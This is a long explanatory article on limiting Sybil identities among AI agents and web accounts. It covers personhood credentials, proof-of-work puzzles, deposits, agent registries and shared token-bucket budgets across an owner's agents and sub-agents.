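Some honest people can't get a credential. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and rejects expired ones, which could exclude a refugee who can't renew a passport. World requires people to visit an Orb, a device that scans their eyes. Other people have documents but don't want to give a company a copy of their passport or a scan of their eyes.

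Defenders of credentials reply that a platform can also offer access without them. Exa lets unverified agents pay, and OpenAI lets people who fail its check keep their existing access. But the unverified route has to be worse than the verified one, or nobody would need a credential to get more access.

Suppose a site allows verified people 100 requests an hour and unverified accounts five. If an unverified account costs ten cents, an agent's owner can get another 100 requests an hour by opening 20 accounts for $2. The credential adds very little protection, because nobody would pay more than $2 to rent one. Cutting the unverified allowance to one request an hour would raise the price of those 100 requests to $10, but an honest person who has no documents would get a hundredth of what a verified person gets.

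Charging for each agent is fairer when the platform wants to cover its costs, since the owner of 1,000 agents pays for all of them. It doesn't help in a vote or a ticket sale, where the platform wants to keep richer people from getting a larger share. There, an appeal to a human reviewer or an in-person check may be the only way to include people without documents.

### One issuer or many

If only one organisation issues credentials, it can decide who gets to use much of the web. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) warns about this when criticising two earlier systems. Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have told websites what browser, operating system and device a visitor was using, and sites could have refused anything not on an approved list. Apple's Private Access Tokens reveal much less about the visitor, but they work only on devices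 whose manufacturer controls what software can run.

sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises a test that Cloudflare proposes for such systems. Anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device or browser and still get access to the web, and developers should stop work on any system that can't allow this.

Mozilla's PACT proposal, which is still a sketch, would let many organisations vouch for people. Any website that can tie each user to something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, could issue endorsements to its users. Another site could accept an endorsement and give the user a credential with a limited balance. That site would learn that the endorsement came from one of the issuers it trusts, but not which one, since that could reveal where the person has an account. An agent could use its owner's credentials, or the company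 running it could vouch for it.

Accepting more issuers also lets each person have more identities. If a ticket site accepts five issuers and a person gets one credential from each, that person can buy 30 tickets under a limit of six. The broker who needed 1,000 people for 6,000 tickets would need only 200. Issuers could prevent this by checking with each other whether someone had already enrolled, but they would then need a shared record of everyone, which is close to having a single issuer again.

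The weakest issuer also determines how much an attacker has to pay. Suppose one issuer requires a $5 VPN subscription and another requires only an email address that costs five cents. An attacker will use email addresses. Because the site can't see which issuer vouched for whom, it can't give VPN subscribers more initial access. Mozilla acknowledges that sites have to set initial access at the level of the weakest issuer.

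Mozilla proposes that sites start each visitor with a low balance and raise it as the visitor behaves well, though an owner with hundreds of agents could wait and build up a balance for each one. It also proposes that sites use encrypted statistics to measure how much abuse came through each issuer, without learning which issuer any particular visitor used. If an issuer accounted for 2% of visitors and 40% of abuse, the site could drop it, but the issuer's honest users would then need an endorsement from another issuer.

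An issuer can also be careless or dishonest. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. A personhood issuer that earned a fee for each credential would have a similar incentive to approve people without checking them, and could sell credentials for people who don't exist. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work. For personhood credentials, an auditor would need to test whether the same person can enrol twice.

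## Making each identity costly

A platform that can't tell which accounts share an owner can still require proof of cost, which is evidence that an identity or an action used up something scarce, such as computing time, money or months of waiting. Requiring this proof for each identity raises *k* in the break-even condition.

| Form | What it uses up | Does an honest user get it back? | What it falls on |
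|---|---|---|---|
| Computational puzzle | Computing time and electricity | No | Identities or actions |
| Entry fee | Money | No | Identities |
| Refundable deposit | The use of the money for a while | Yes, except the interest | Usually identities |
| Payment per action | Money | No | Actions |
| Waiting period | Time | No | Identities |
| Earned history | Time and activity | Partly, if the activity was worth doing anyway | Identities |

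Splitting requests across many identities costs more only if there is a charge for each identity. With a $10 entry fee per account, using fifty accounts instead of one costs an extra $490, while a flat fee per request comes to the same total either way.

### From junk mail to Hashcash

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring anyone sending an email to first solve a moderately hard computational problem. Someone writing to a few friends would hardly notice, but a spammer would have to solve millions. Their scheme needed a central authority with a secret key.

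Adam Back's Hashcash, which he invented independently and published in 1997, needs no authority. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number together, changing the number until the output starts with enough zeros. Each extra binary zero doubles the average work, but the recipient can always check the answer with a single hash. Because the address and time are part of the input, the sender can't reuse a solution for other recipients or stockpile solutions long in advance.

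Jakobsson and Juels (1999) first formally defined proof of work in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*. Others applied it to servers through client puzzles, which *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes. A server that uses them commits resources to a connection only after the visitor's computer has solved a puzzle.

### How hard the puzzle has to be

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop spam if every email required one. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

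They began with a spammer who buys computers. Each costs at most $1 a day to own and run, and the spammer also wants $1 a day in profit. In 2004 spammers charged about 0.005 cents per message, so each computer had to send 40,000 messages a day. A puzzle that took just over two seconds per message would prevent that. But if spam became scarce, the price could return to its earlier peak of 0.1 cents. Each computer would then need to send only 2,000 messages a day, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

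That limit is 33 times what the average computer sent. However, spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles of the time ran four times faster on some computers than on others, which cuts the margin to about eight times.

Spammers can also use other people's computers by infecting them with a virus. Suppose they control a million computers, and the goal is to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email. The world sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so each hijacked computer would have to be limited to 250 spam messages a day. The puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds, and the margin would fall to about four.

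Laurie and Clayton then compared these limits with a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| | Spammer buys computers | Spammers hijack a million |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin over the average sender | 8 | 4 |
| Honest senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest senders over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because a spammer's computers run all night, while many people switched theirs on just before sending mail. Some of those people could have left their computers on and let the mail go out late, so the puzzle would only have delayed them.

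The calculation also shows that puzzles add little financial cost. On a computer that costs $1 a day, 43 seconds of work costs a twentieth of a cent. A sign-up puzzle would have to keep that computer busy for 20 days to add $20 to the cost of an account.

### Replies to the calculation

Back objected that a sender might need to solve a proof-of-work puzzle only for the first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this could change the numbers but said it would add many complications. By then, Back was using Hashcash less strictly, to make filters less likely to mistake a legitimate message for spam, and a message without a solution could still get through.

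Camp and Liu proposed basing a puzzle's difficulty on the sending computer's history. According to an article on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, they noted that when a computer sends mail for the first time, the chance that the mail is spam is more than 95%. New senders would therefore face harder puzzles. But a hijacked computer with a good record would presumably still get easier ones. The article also reports that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers had made puzzles unusable against spam.

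Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* suggested sending puzzles only to senders whose messages a spam filter flags as suspicious. An honest sender who is wrongly flagged then loses some computing time instead of the message. This is an improvement, but the scheme relies mostly on the filter to separate honest senders from spammers.

### Puzzles against web crawlers

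Websites have revived puzzles to hold back the programs that collect text for AI companies. The best-known tool is Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle much like Hashcash's before it shows the page. In a discussion under *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, the operators of two Finnish publishing services report that Anubis cut their traffic by 60–70% and that no visitor had complained of being blocked.

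Blocked readers may simply leave, though. Duke Libraries, which also uses Anubis, advises them to allow cookies, turn on JavaScript or try another browser. If that fails, they can fill in a form, which staff usually answer within five business days.

The cost of computing probably explains little of the fall in traffic. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, calculates that the default puzzle takes about 65,000 hashes and admits the visitor for a week. A free cloud server can do about 2 million hashes a second, so it could solve a puzzle for each of 11,508 sites in six minutes. (That is the number of people who had starred the project on GitHub, which Ormandy used as a stand-in for the number of sites. With ten times as many sites, the server would still need only an hour a week.)

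Anubis mainly stops programs that can't run JavaScript. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, it blocked all three simple download tools but let through all three browser automation tools and every AI agent. Its protection may not last, as Scrappey, a company that sells web-scraping tools, quotes the code-hosting site Codeberg as saying in August 2025 that many AI scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles. By then, Codeberg had kept most of them out for several months.

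A puzzle that a browser can solve in one or two seconds, like the one in *NGCaptcha* (2025), does little to limit identities. A single computer could solve enough of these puzzles for 1,000 accounts in about half an hour. An AI agent probably uses far more computing power to read the sign-up page than to solve the puzzle.

### When a deposit deters

A deposit can be much larger than a fee because honest users get it back. Let *D* be the deposit, *q* the chance that the platform keeps it, and *i* the interest rate over the time that the platform holds it. If a Sybil identity would otherwise make a profit of *P*, the deposit deters its owner when

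*D* × (*q* + *i*) > *P*

An honest user who never loses the deposit pays only *D* × *i*.

An account might make a $20 profit in eight weeks, after which its owner closes it and asks for the $100 deposit back. At 5% annual interest, the owner has forgone 77 cents in interest on the deposit.

| Deposit | Chance of losing it | Sybil owner's profit per account | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
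| None | – | $20.00 | $0 |
| $100 | 0% | $19.23 | $0.77 |
| $100 | 10% | $9.23 | $0.77 |
| $100 | 20% | −$0.77 | $0.77 |
| $400 | 5% | −$3.08 | $3.08 |
| $2,600 | 0% | $0 | $20.00 |

If the platform never detects misconduct, a $100 deposit costs the account's owner only 77 cents in interest. An owner with 50 accounts has to tie up $5,000, but the interest on that is only $38, against a profit of $1,000. To remove the profit through interest alone, the platform would have to raise the deposit to $2,600 for everyone.

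A larger deposit can make up for weak detection, but it also makes mistakes more expensive. If the platform wrongly keeps 1% of honest users' deposits, raising the deposit from $100 to $400 raises the average loss per honest user from $1 to $4, and those who lose the full $400 may not be able to afford it.

The platform also has to hold the deposit long enough to find the misconduct. If it returns the money the day after a ticket sale, a broker can use the same $5,000 for 50 new accounts at the next sale. Holding it for three months would give the platform time to investigate, but would also tie up honest buyers' money.

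Deposits work much better if the platform can link accounts. If an owner has 50 accounts and the platform has an independent 2% chance of catching each one, it has a 64% chance of catching at least one. If catching one exposes the rest and the platform keeps every deposit, *q* rises from 2% to 64%, and a $32 deposit is enough to remove the $20 profit.

### Registries with almost no entry cost

The Ethereum registry in which one wallet held 779 agent IDs follows the ERC-8004 standard. In its draft form, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required no deposit or identity check to register and left penalties to other systems. Registering an agent costs little more than the network's transaction fee, and one transaction can register many agents. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agent IDs, almost half of the total.

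*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers three networks up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
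| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Many of the agents look like copies. About 98,700 had a usable description, but there were only 14,530 different descriptions, and the 50 most common covered 77% of those agents. This doesn't prove that they share owners, since a platform may give thousands of customers the same template.

The registry bars owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can still do it from a new wallet. One top rating was enough to raise the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. On Base, that review cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments. Nobody has measured how much extra business a better rating brings, but even a small amount would cover the cost of the review.

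The study flagged reviewers whose first funds came, directly or through other wallets, from the same source. It excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as sources, but an exchange can also pay customers from an ordinary wallet, so some flagged reviewers may be independent. The largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels, which is better evidence of automation than shared funding.

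Automated reviews can be honest, but reviews from one source are not independent opinions. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, one address wrote 645 of the 980 reviews, covering 576 agents. Nearly all 645 concerned whether an agent was running or could be trusted, which suggests that the address belonged to a monitoring service.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends making reviewers risk a deposit, or giving more weight to reviews backed by larger payments. An owner could get around the payment rule by paying their own agent from another wallet, losing only the transaction fees and any commission. A participant in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, argues that a small deposit gives too little security for most uses unless there is also a way to verify work and settle disputes.

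*AgentValve* (2026) limits what Sybil identities can gain but doesn't make them more expensive. Each agent sets limits on how much it will trust others with, and an attacker can't raise honest agents' limits by adding identities. If honest agents will risk $50 in total on an attacker's group, the group can't get more by growing from three identities to 3,000. But an honest newcomer can't get anything until someone trusts them.

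### Waiting periods and aged identities

A platform can also give new identities little weight until they have existed for a while or built up a good record. But accounts can age at the same time, so someone with a thousand of them waits no longer than someone with one.

Suppose an owner wants nine working accounts, each of which lasts eight weeks in use. If new accounts have to wait four weeks before they can be used, the owner needs an average of four or five more in reserve. After the first month, the owner has as many working accounts as it would without the wait. Each account still costs and earns the same, so the wait hardly changes the break-even point.

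A waiting period is more useful against owners who couldn't have planned ahead. If a concert is announced on Monday and tickets go on sale on Friday, a rule that accounts must be 30 days old stops anyone from opening 500 new accounts to buy them. The rule also shuts out fans who have never used the site, and it doesn't stop a broker who keeps old accounts ready.

Giving newcomers little weight also works only if there aren't too many of them. If a new identity's vote counts for a twentieth of an established one's, 1,000 new identities have as much influence as 50 established members.

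Requiring activity as well as age means each identity takes more work to prepare, though agents can do routine work with little effort. Johnson's rules send newcomers' contributions to a separate queue for closer checking. To stop people from relying on old reputations, the system gradually discounts past successes and failures, but it discounts both at the same rate, so an idle agent keeps its score. An agent with 45 successes and 5 failures has a score of 90%. After 100 idle rounds at the rate used in Johnson's simulation, these count as about 16.6 and 1.8, and the score is still 90%. Voting weight depends on the score rather than on the amount of evidence behind it, so an owner could build up an agent's reputation and then leave it idle until a vote mattered. Reducing the score during long absences would prevent this, but would also penalise honest members who took a break.

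Owners can also buy identities that someone else has aged. A later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard makes each agent ID a token that its owner can transfer, and attaches reviews to the ID. A registry could reset an agent's reputation when its owner transfers the token, but a seller could avoid a recorded transfer by giving the buyer the key to the wallet that holds it.

### Who bears the cost

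A flat charge per account is harder on people with little money than on well-funded attackers. The ticket broker Key had an estimated gross margin of about $540 per account, so a $60 fee would not have stopped it. A fan who goes to one concert a year would pay the same $60 for a single account.

Deposits are fairer only if people can spare the money. Someone who has to borrow $100 at 30% interest pays $30 a year to keep a deposit in place, while a company that could have earned 5% on the same amount forgoes $5. Puzzles similarly disadvantage people with slow devices. Laurie and Clayton note that work taking ten seconds on a fast PC in 2004 could take an hour or more on a handheld computer. Puzzles that depend on memory speed narrow the gap, but a device that is four times slower still needs 40 seconds for a puzzle that a faster one solves in ten.

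A platform could waive the charge for people who can't afford it, but if anyone can get a waiver by asking, a Sybil owner can ask 100 times. Requiring proof of low income would stop most of that, but the platform would have to collect the kind of personal information that a charge was supposed to make unnecessary. The platform could instead let people choose between paying $20 and waiting a month. This helps honest people with more time than money, but patient Sybil owners will also wait, so the fee will deter only owners in a hurry.

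Charges that rise with total use would fall more heavily on large owners. If an owner's first identity cost $1, the second $2, and so on, 50 identities would cost $1,275. This works only if the platform knows that all 50 have the same owner. Otherwise the owner can register each one as a first identity and pay $50. The rule would then penalize honest owners, because a company that openly registered 50 agents under its own name would pay $1,275.

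## One budget for all of an owner's agents

A platform that knows which agents share an owner can give them a single request allowance instead of charging for each agent. The owner can then run any number of agents, but starting another brings no extra requests.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket, which is a counter of available tokens. (These tokens are unrelated to cryptocurrency or to the word fragments that models process.) Each request uses up one token, and the platform adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the platform refuses or delays further requests.

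If a bucket holds 100 tokens and refills at 1,000 a minute, its owner can send at most 100 + 1,000 × *t* requests in *t* minutes. A counter that resets every minute is less strict, because an owner could send 1,000 requests just before the reset and another 1,000 just after it.

Anthropic limits each organisation to 300 "create" requests and 600 "read" requests a minute, shared across all the agents Anthropic hosts for it, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A company with 50 such agents could therefore average 12 read requests a minute per agent.

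### A tree of buckets

Agents can start sub-agents, so a platform also needs a rule for dividing an allowance. It can arrange the buckets in a tree, with the owner at the top, the owner's agents below, and their sub-agents below them. A new sub-agent gets part of its parent's rate instead of a fresh allowance:

```
start_subagent(parent, share):
    if share > parent.rate - parent.lent:
        refuse
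    parent.lent = parent.lent + share
    create child with rate = share and lent = 0

send_request(agent):
    in one indivisible step:
        refill the buckets of the agent, its parent
          and so on up to the owner
        if any of these buckets is empty:
            refuse
        remove one token from each of them
    forward the request
```

Every request takes a token from the owner's bucket as well as the agent's, so the total can't exceed the owner's limit no matter how many agents there are. Restarting an agent to get a full bucket doesn't help either, because the restart doesn't refill the owner's bucket.

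Several designs work roughly this way. In *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, a sub-agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and the protocol also deducts everything the sub-agent spends from the parent's budget. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, treats a sub-agent's allowance as a loan from its parent. It refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget and returns the loan to the parent when the sub-agent retires.

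*Bounded Agents* (2026) requires that budget ceilings never increase as work passes from the user to an agent and on to its sub-agents. That rule alone would not keep total spending within the parent agent's budget. A parent with $100 could give ten sub-agents a ceiling of $100 each without breaking the rule, and together they could spend $1,000. To prevent this, either the sub-agents' budgets have to add up to no more than the parent's, or the platform has to keep a running total for the whole tree of agents.

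*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the first approach works. An agent without sub-agents can't exceed its own budget. If a parent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents fit within the parent's budget, its whole branch stays within that budget. Repeating this argument up the tree covers every agent. The system can check the budgets before it calls any model.

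### An owner with 50 agents

Suppose a platform allows an owner 1,000 requests a minute, and the owner runs 50 agents and then starts 50 more. The table leaves out the short burst that a full bucket allows.

| Rule | Total with 50 agents | Total with 100 agents | Average per agent with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per agent | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 20 per agent | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 shared by all | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

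With a cap of 100 requests a minute per agent, the owner's 50 agents already get five times the intended total, and the new agents double that. The platform could lower the cap to 20, which gives the right total for 50 agents, but the owner could exceed that total by starting another. The lower cap would also restrict an honest owner with a single agent to 20 requests a minute.

With a shared budget, the new agents halve the average allowance per agent. They may still be useful for working on several tasks at once, but they don't increase the total. If one of the original agents had a share of 20 requests and started the 50 new agents, they would have to divide those 20 requests, and the other 49 original agents would be unaffected.

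An owner can still get another 1,000 requests a minute by posing as a second owner. How hard that is depends on how well the platform links accounts or checks identities.

### Spending from the same counter at once

A large platform handles requests on many servers. If one token is left and 50 agents send requests at once, 50 servers could each read the balance as one and let a request through. Checking the balance and removing the token must therefore be one indivisible step, as in the pseudocode. Every request then has to wait for the same counter, and if the counter fails, the platform must either stop serving the owner or stop enforcing the limit.

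A budget is harder to enforce when the platform doesn't know in advance what a request will cost. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes a budget for a whole group of agents, but its monitor checks spending between actions, so a single expensive call can exceed the budget. The platform could instead reserve the most that a call might cost and return the difference afterwards. Suppose calls usually cost 2 cents but can cost 10, and $1 is left. Reserving the maximum lets only ten calls run at once, although the budget would cover 50 typical calls. If the platform allowed all 50, they could cost up to $5.

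### Allowances leased to separate servers

A platform can avoid consulting a central counter for every request by leasing part of the owner's allowance to each data centre. If it has four data centres and the owner is allowed 1,000 requests a minute, each could get 250. But if all the owner's agents connect to the same data centre, they get only 250, and the other 750 go unused. Leasing 25 requests at a time would reduce the waste. The busy data centre would contact the central counter about 40 times a minute instead of 1,000, and the other three would hold at most 75 unused requests in total.

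Leases are also necessary if the servers have to keep working when they lose contact with each other. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that two disconnected servers can't both be free to spend the same unit, because neither can tell whether the other has already spent it. Each server therefore needs its own share before the connection fails.

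Taking back an agent's unused share can also cause overspending. In Zhu and Wang's example, an owner authorises two payments, one each for agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the system assumes A has failed and makes its allowance available again. B spends that allowance on a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, making three in total.

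Zhu and Wang would keep A's unit reserved until the system has reliable proof of whether the payment happened, or permanently count it as used. This caution makes sense for payments or concert tickets. For a limit on web requests that refills every minute, an occasional extra request matters much less than losing part of the allowance.

### Idle shares and faulty agents

If 50 agents each have a fixed share of 20 requests a minute and only ten are busy, those ten can send 200 requests a minute while the other 800 go unused. *Agent Contracts* holds back 10–15% of the total budget for unexpected needs and divides the rest equally, according to the estimated difficulty of each task, or by negotiation. When an agent finishes, its unused budget returns to a common pool. But an agent that spends hours waiting for an email hasn't finished, so it would keep its share.

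When all requests go through the owner's bucket, the agents' limits can safely add up to more than the owner's limit. Each of the 50 agents could have a limit of 100 requests a minute, which lets ten busy agents use the owner's whole 1,000. If the other 40 then start sending requests, they have to compete for tokens. The platform could prevent this by guaranteeing each agent five requests a minute, or 250 in total, and sharing the other 750 among whichever agents need them.

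Limits on individual agents also reduce the damage a faulty agent can do. Without them, an agent that keeps retrying a failed task could use up the whole budget and stop the owner's other 49 agents from working. A limit of 100 per agent would restrict it to a tenth of the budget. In a case study in *SPOQ* (2026), a runaway agent used about $15 of model usage before anyone noticed. *SPOQ* recommends issuing a warning when an agent reaches 80% of its limit, slowing it at 90% and stopping it at 100%.

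The length of the budget period also matters. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily API credit. Each agent uses the service freely because this helps with its own task, so together they use up the credit long before it resets. A budget that refills every minute would let them resume almost immediately, but it would not limit their daily bill as tightly.

Owners can do some of this themselves. *HiveMind* (2026) puts a program between the owner's agents and the AI provider, tracks how much of the provider's limit remains, and pauses agents before they reach it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allows 20 sub-agents to run at once by default, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that resumed sub-agents can push the number above 20 and that one mode doesn't enforce the limit. Limiting the number of agents also doesn't cap how much each one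 spends.

With a shared budget, someone who steals one agent's key can also use up the allowance for all the owner's agents. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to tools, requires a limit for each combination of key and network address, partly to contain a stolen key, and makes limits for a whole customer optional. A platform needs both kinds of limit to guard against both stolen keys and owners who split their activity across many agents.

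### Agents with no known owner

A platform can't give an owner's agents a shared budget if it doesn't know who owns them. It can put all agents whose owners are unknown in one pool with a fixed budget, so that extra identities compete for that budget instead of adding to it.

Suppose the pool allows 1,000 requests a minute, divided equally among the agents using it, and 100 honest people have one agent each. Each person gets ten requests. If an attacker adds 900 agents, the attacker gets 900 requests and each honest person gets one. With separate allowances of ten per agent, the honest people would still get ten each, but the attacker would get 9,000.

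The pool also reduces the gain from each new identity. The attacker's first agent gets about ten requests a minute, but the 217th adds slightly less than one. If an identity costs as much as one request a minute is worth over its lifetime, the attacker should stop at 216 agents. Those agents take 68% of the pool and leave each honest person about three requests a minute instead of ten. The pool therefore protects the platform and its identified customers better than it protects honest anonymous users.

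Reserving capacity for the pool at least keeps identified customers from crowding it out completely. A small limit per agent also helps when the platform would otherwise serve requests in the order they arrive. With a limit of five, one fast agent couldn't take all 1,000 requests, but an attacker with 200 agents still could.

The platform could also divide the pool by network. If ten networks each get 100 requests a minute and the attacker's 900 agents all use one of them, they crowd out only the honest people on that network. The attacker can use proxies to spread agents across networks, but proxies cost money. A network that carries thousands of honest mobile users would need a larger share than a small office's network.

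*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a more generous approach for ordinary websites. Anonymous agents would get limited free access, and agents that prove whom they represent would get the access their user's subscription allows. Sites would block agents only for malicious behaviour. Each publisher would set its own limits, and so would still have to decide whether anonymous agents get separate allowances or share a pool.

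An identified owner can also send extra agents to the anonymous pool. This is a reason to keep the pool's total budget small, even though this disadvantages people without credentials.

### Counting across platforms

A budget on one platform doesn't limit activity on others. If five sellers each limit a buyer to six tickets for the same concert, one person can buy 30. To enforce an overall limit of six, the sellers need a shared record of purchases and some way to recognise the same buyer.

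Sellers could use a common identifier for each owner, like the number the SEC gives large traders. This is easy to use and works for companies as well as people, but it would let sellers link everything each customer does on their sites.

A private pseudonym would reveal less. If the buyer's phone derived it using the concert's name but not the seller's, all five sellers would see the same pseudonym for that concert and could add up its purchases. The sellers would have to agree on exactly how to write the concert's name, because a different spelling would produce a different pseudonym and let the buyer get another six tickets. They would also need a way to reserve tickets on the shared record, or someone could exceed the limit by placing orders with all five at once.

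China's planned identity system for agents shows how protecting privacy can prevent websites from counting all of an owner's agents together. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), one government agency knows the owner's identity, another knows which agents belong to which pseudonym, and websites see neither. The authorities can trace the owner by going to both agencies. Sub-agents that use the same connection software as their parent inherit its link to the owner.

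A website in this system could trace a serious fraud through the authorities, but it couldn't tell that 50 agents had the same owner, so it couldn't apply one cap to them or recognise a banned owner's next agent. The agency that links agents to pseudonyms could do the counting, but it would need to know what the agents were doing on each site. He and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can already identify an owner, because the separation between them is institutional rather than cryptographic.

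Whoever runs a shared count gains power over every participating site, and one mistaken link could shut someone out of all of them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares some proposed sanctions for agents with medieval outlawry. An agent that broke the rules would lose its registration, and others would have to refuse to deal with it or risk sanctions themselves. This would be a strong deterrent, but a wrongful sanction would be very hard to live with. People who couldn't get the common credential would also be excluded from every site that required it.

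These drawbacks are easiest to justify when the sites are dividing the same scarce resource, such as seats at one concert. A company that uses three AI providers because each has limited capacity isn't evading anything, so a common count would mean collecting information about the company for little benefit. A pseudonym that works for only one concert also does less damage if someone misuses it than a permanent identifier does.

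### Violations that follow the owner

An owner's agents can share a bad record as well as a budget. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation deters misconduct less when an agent can quickly resume business and its owner faces no serious consequences.

In *From Specification to Deployment* (Kroehl, 2026), the registry that compares agents' endorsers also records violations under the owner's identifier instead of the agent's. If the owner deletes an agent and registers another, the new agent inherits the record. An owner who also creates a new owner identifier may have to pass another identity check. Otherwise they start with no trust and must collect endorsements in three different fields, such as shopping, travel and sports, which slows a fresh start but doesn't prevent it.

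Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, use signed records to link each agent to its owner and to limit what the agent may do and for how long. Their design doesn't carry violations over to new agents. Their theorem about "Sybil and impersonation resistance" shows only that an attacker can't pass as someone else's agent. They rely on blockchain fees to discourage mass registration, but fees are a weak deterrent where registering an agent is as cheap as it is on Ethereum.

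Inherited records can be unfair to large owners. If agents break a rule by accident once in 10,000 tasks, a company whose agents do 100,000 tasks a month will have about ten violations a month, while a hobbyist whose agents do 100 tasks a month will have about one every eight years. Counting violations per task would correct for this, but an owner could then hide serious violations among thousands of easy tasks. To prevent that, a platform could reduce an owner's shared budget after a single serious violation, regardless of how many tasks its agents have done. The owner could not undo the reduction by starting new agents.

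### The August 2026 framework and the tests so far

The framework that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government recommends many of these controls:

- ceilings on how many sub-agents run at once, how often they call services and how much they consume
- hard limits on actions, spending and tool use, either per agent or for a whole group of agents working together
- quotas, prices or rationing for shared resources
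- at most one root credential per person, with each agent tied to the person behind it

Of the two kinds of hard limit, only the group-wide limit stays fixed when the owner adds agents. Where several organisations share a resource, Reid and colleagues want the shared system to enforce the limits, since an organisation that voluntarily restrains its agents would lose out to those that don't. They also suggest automatic slowdowns or pauses when total use gets too high, with secret thresholds so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But secrecy would make it harder for honest owners to plan.

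These are recommendations, and the evidence for the newer designs is mostly proofs and small tests.

| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| *Agent Contracts* | No group overspending in a trial with three agents and 50 topics |
| Zhu and Wang | Proofs, automated checks of a small model, and crash tests with two processes |
| Kroehl | A working registry with dozens of agents, but no large-scale test under attack |
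| He and colleagues | No measurements, because the paper predates the launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Ramil and colleagues | Proofs and a worked example |

Zhu and Wang's crash tests and the trial of *Agent Contracts* checked whether a budget holds for agents that the system already groups together. Neither tested what happens when an owner registers half of their agents under another name.
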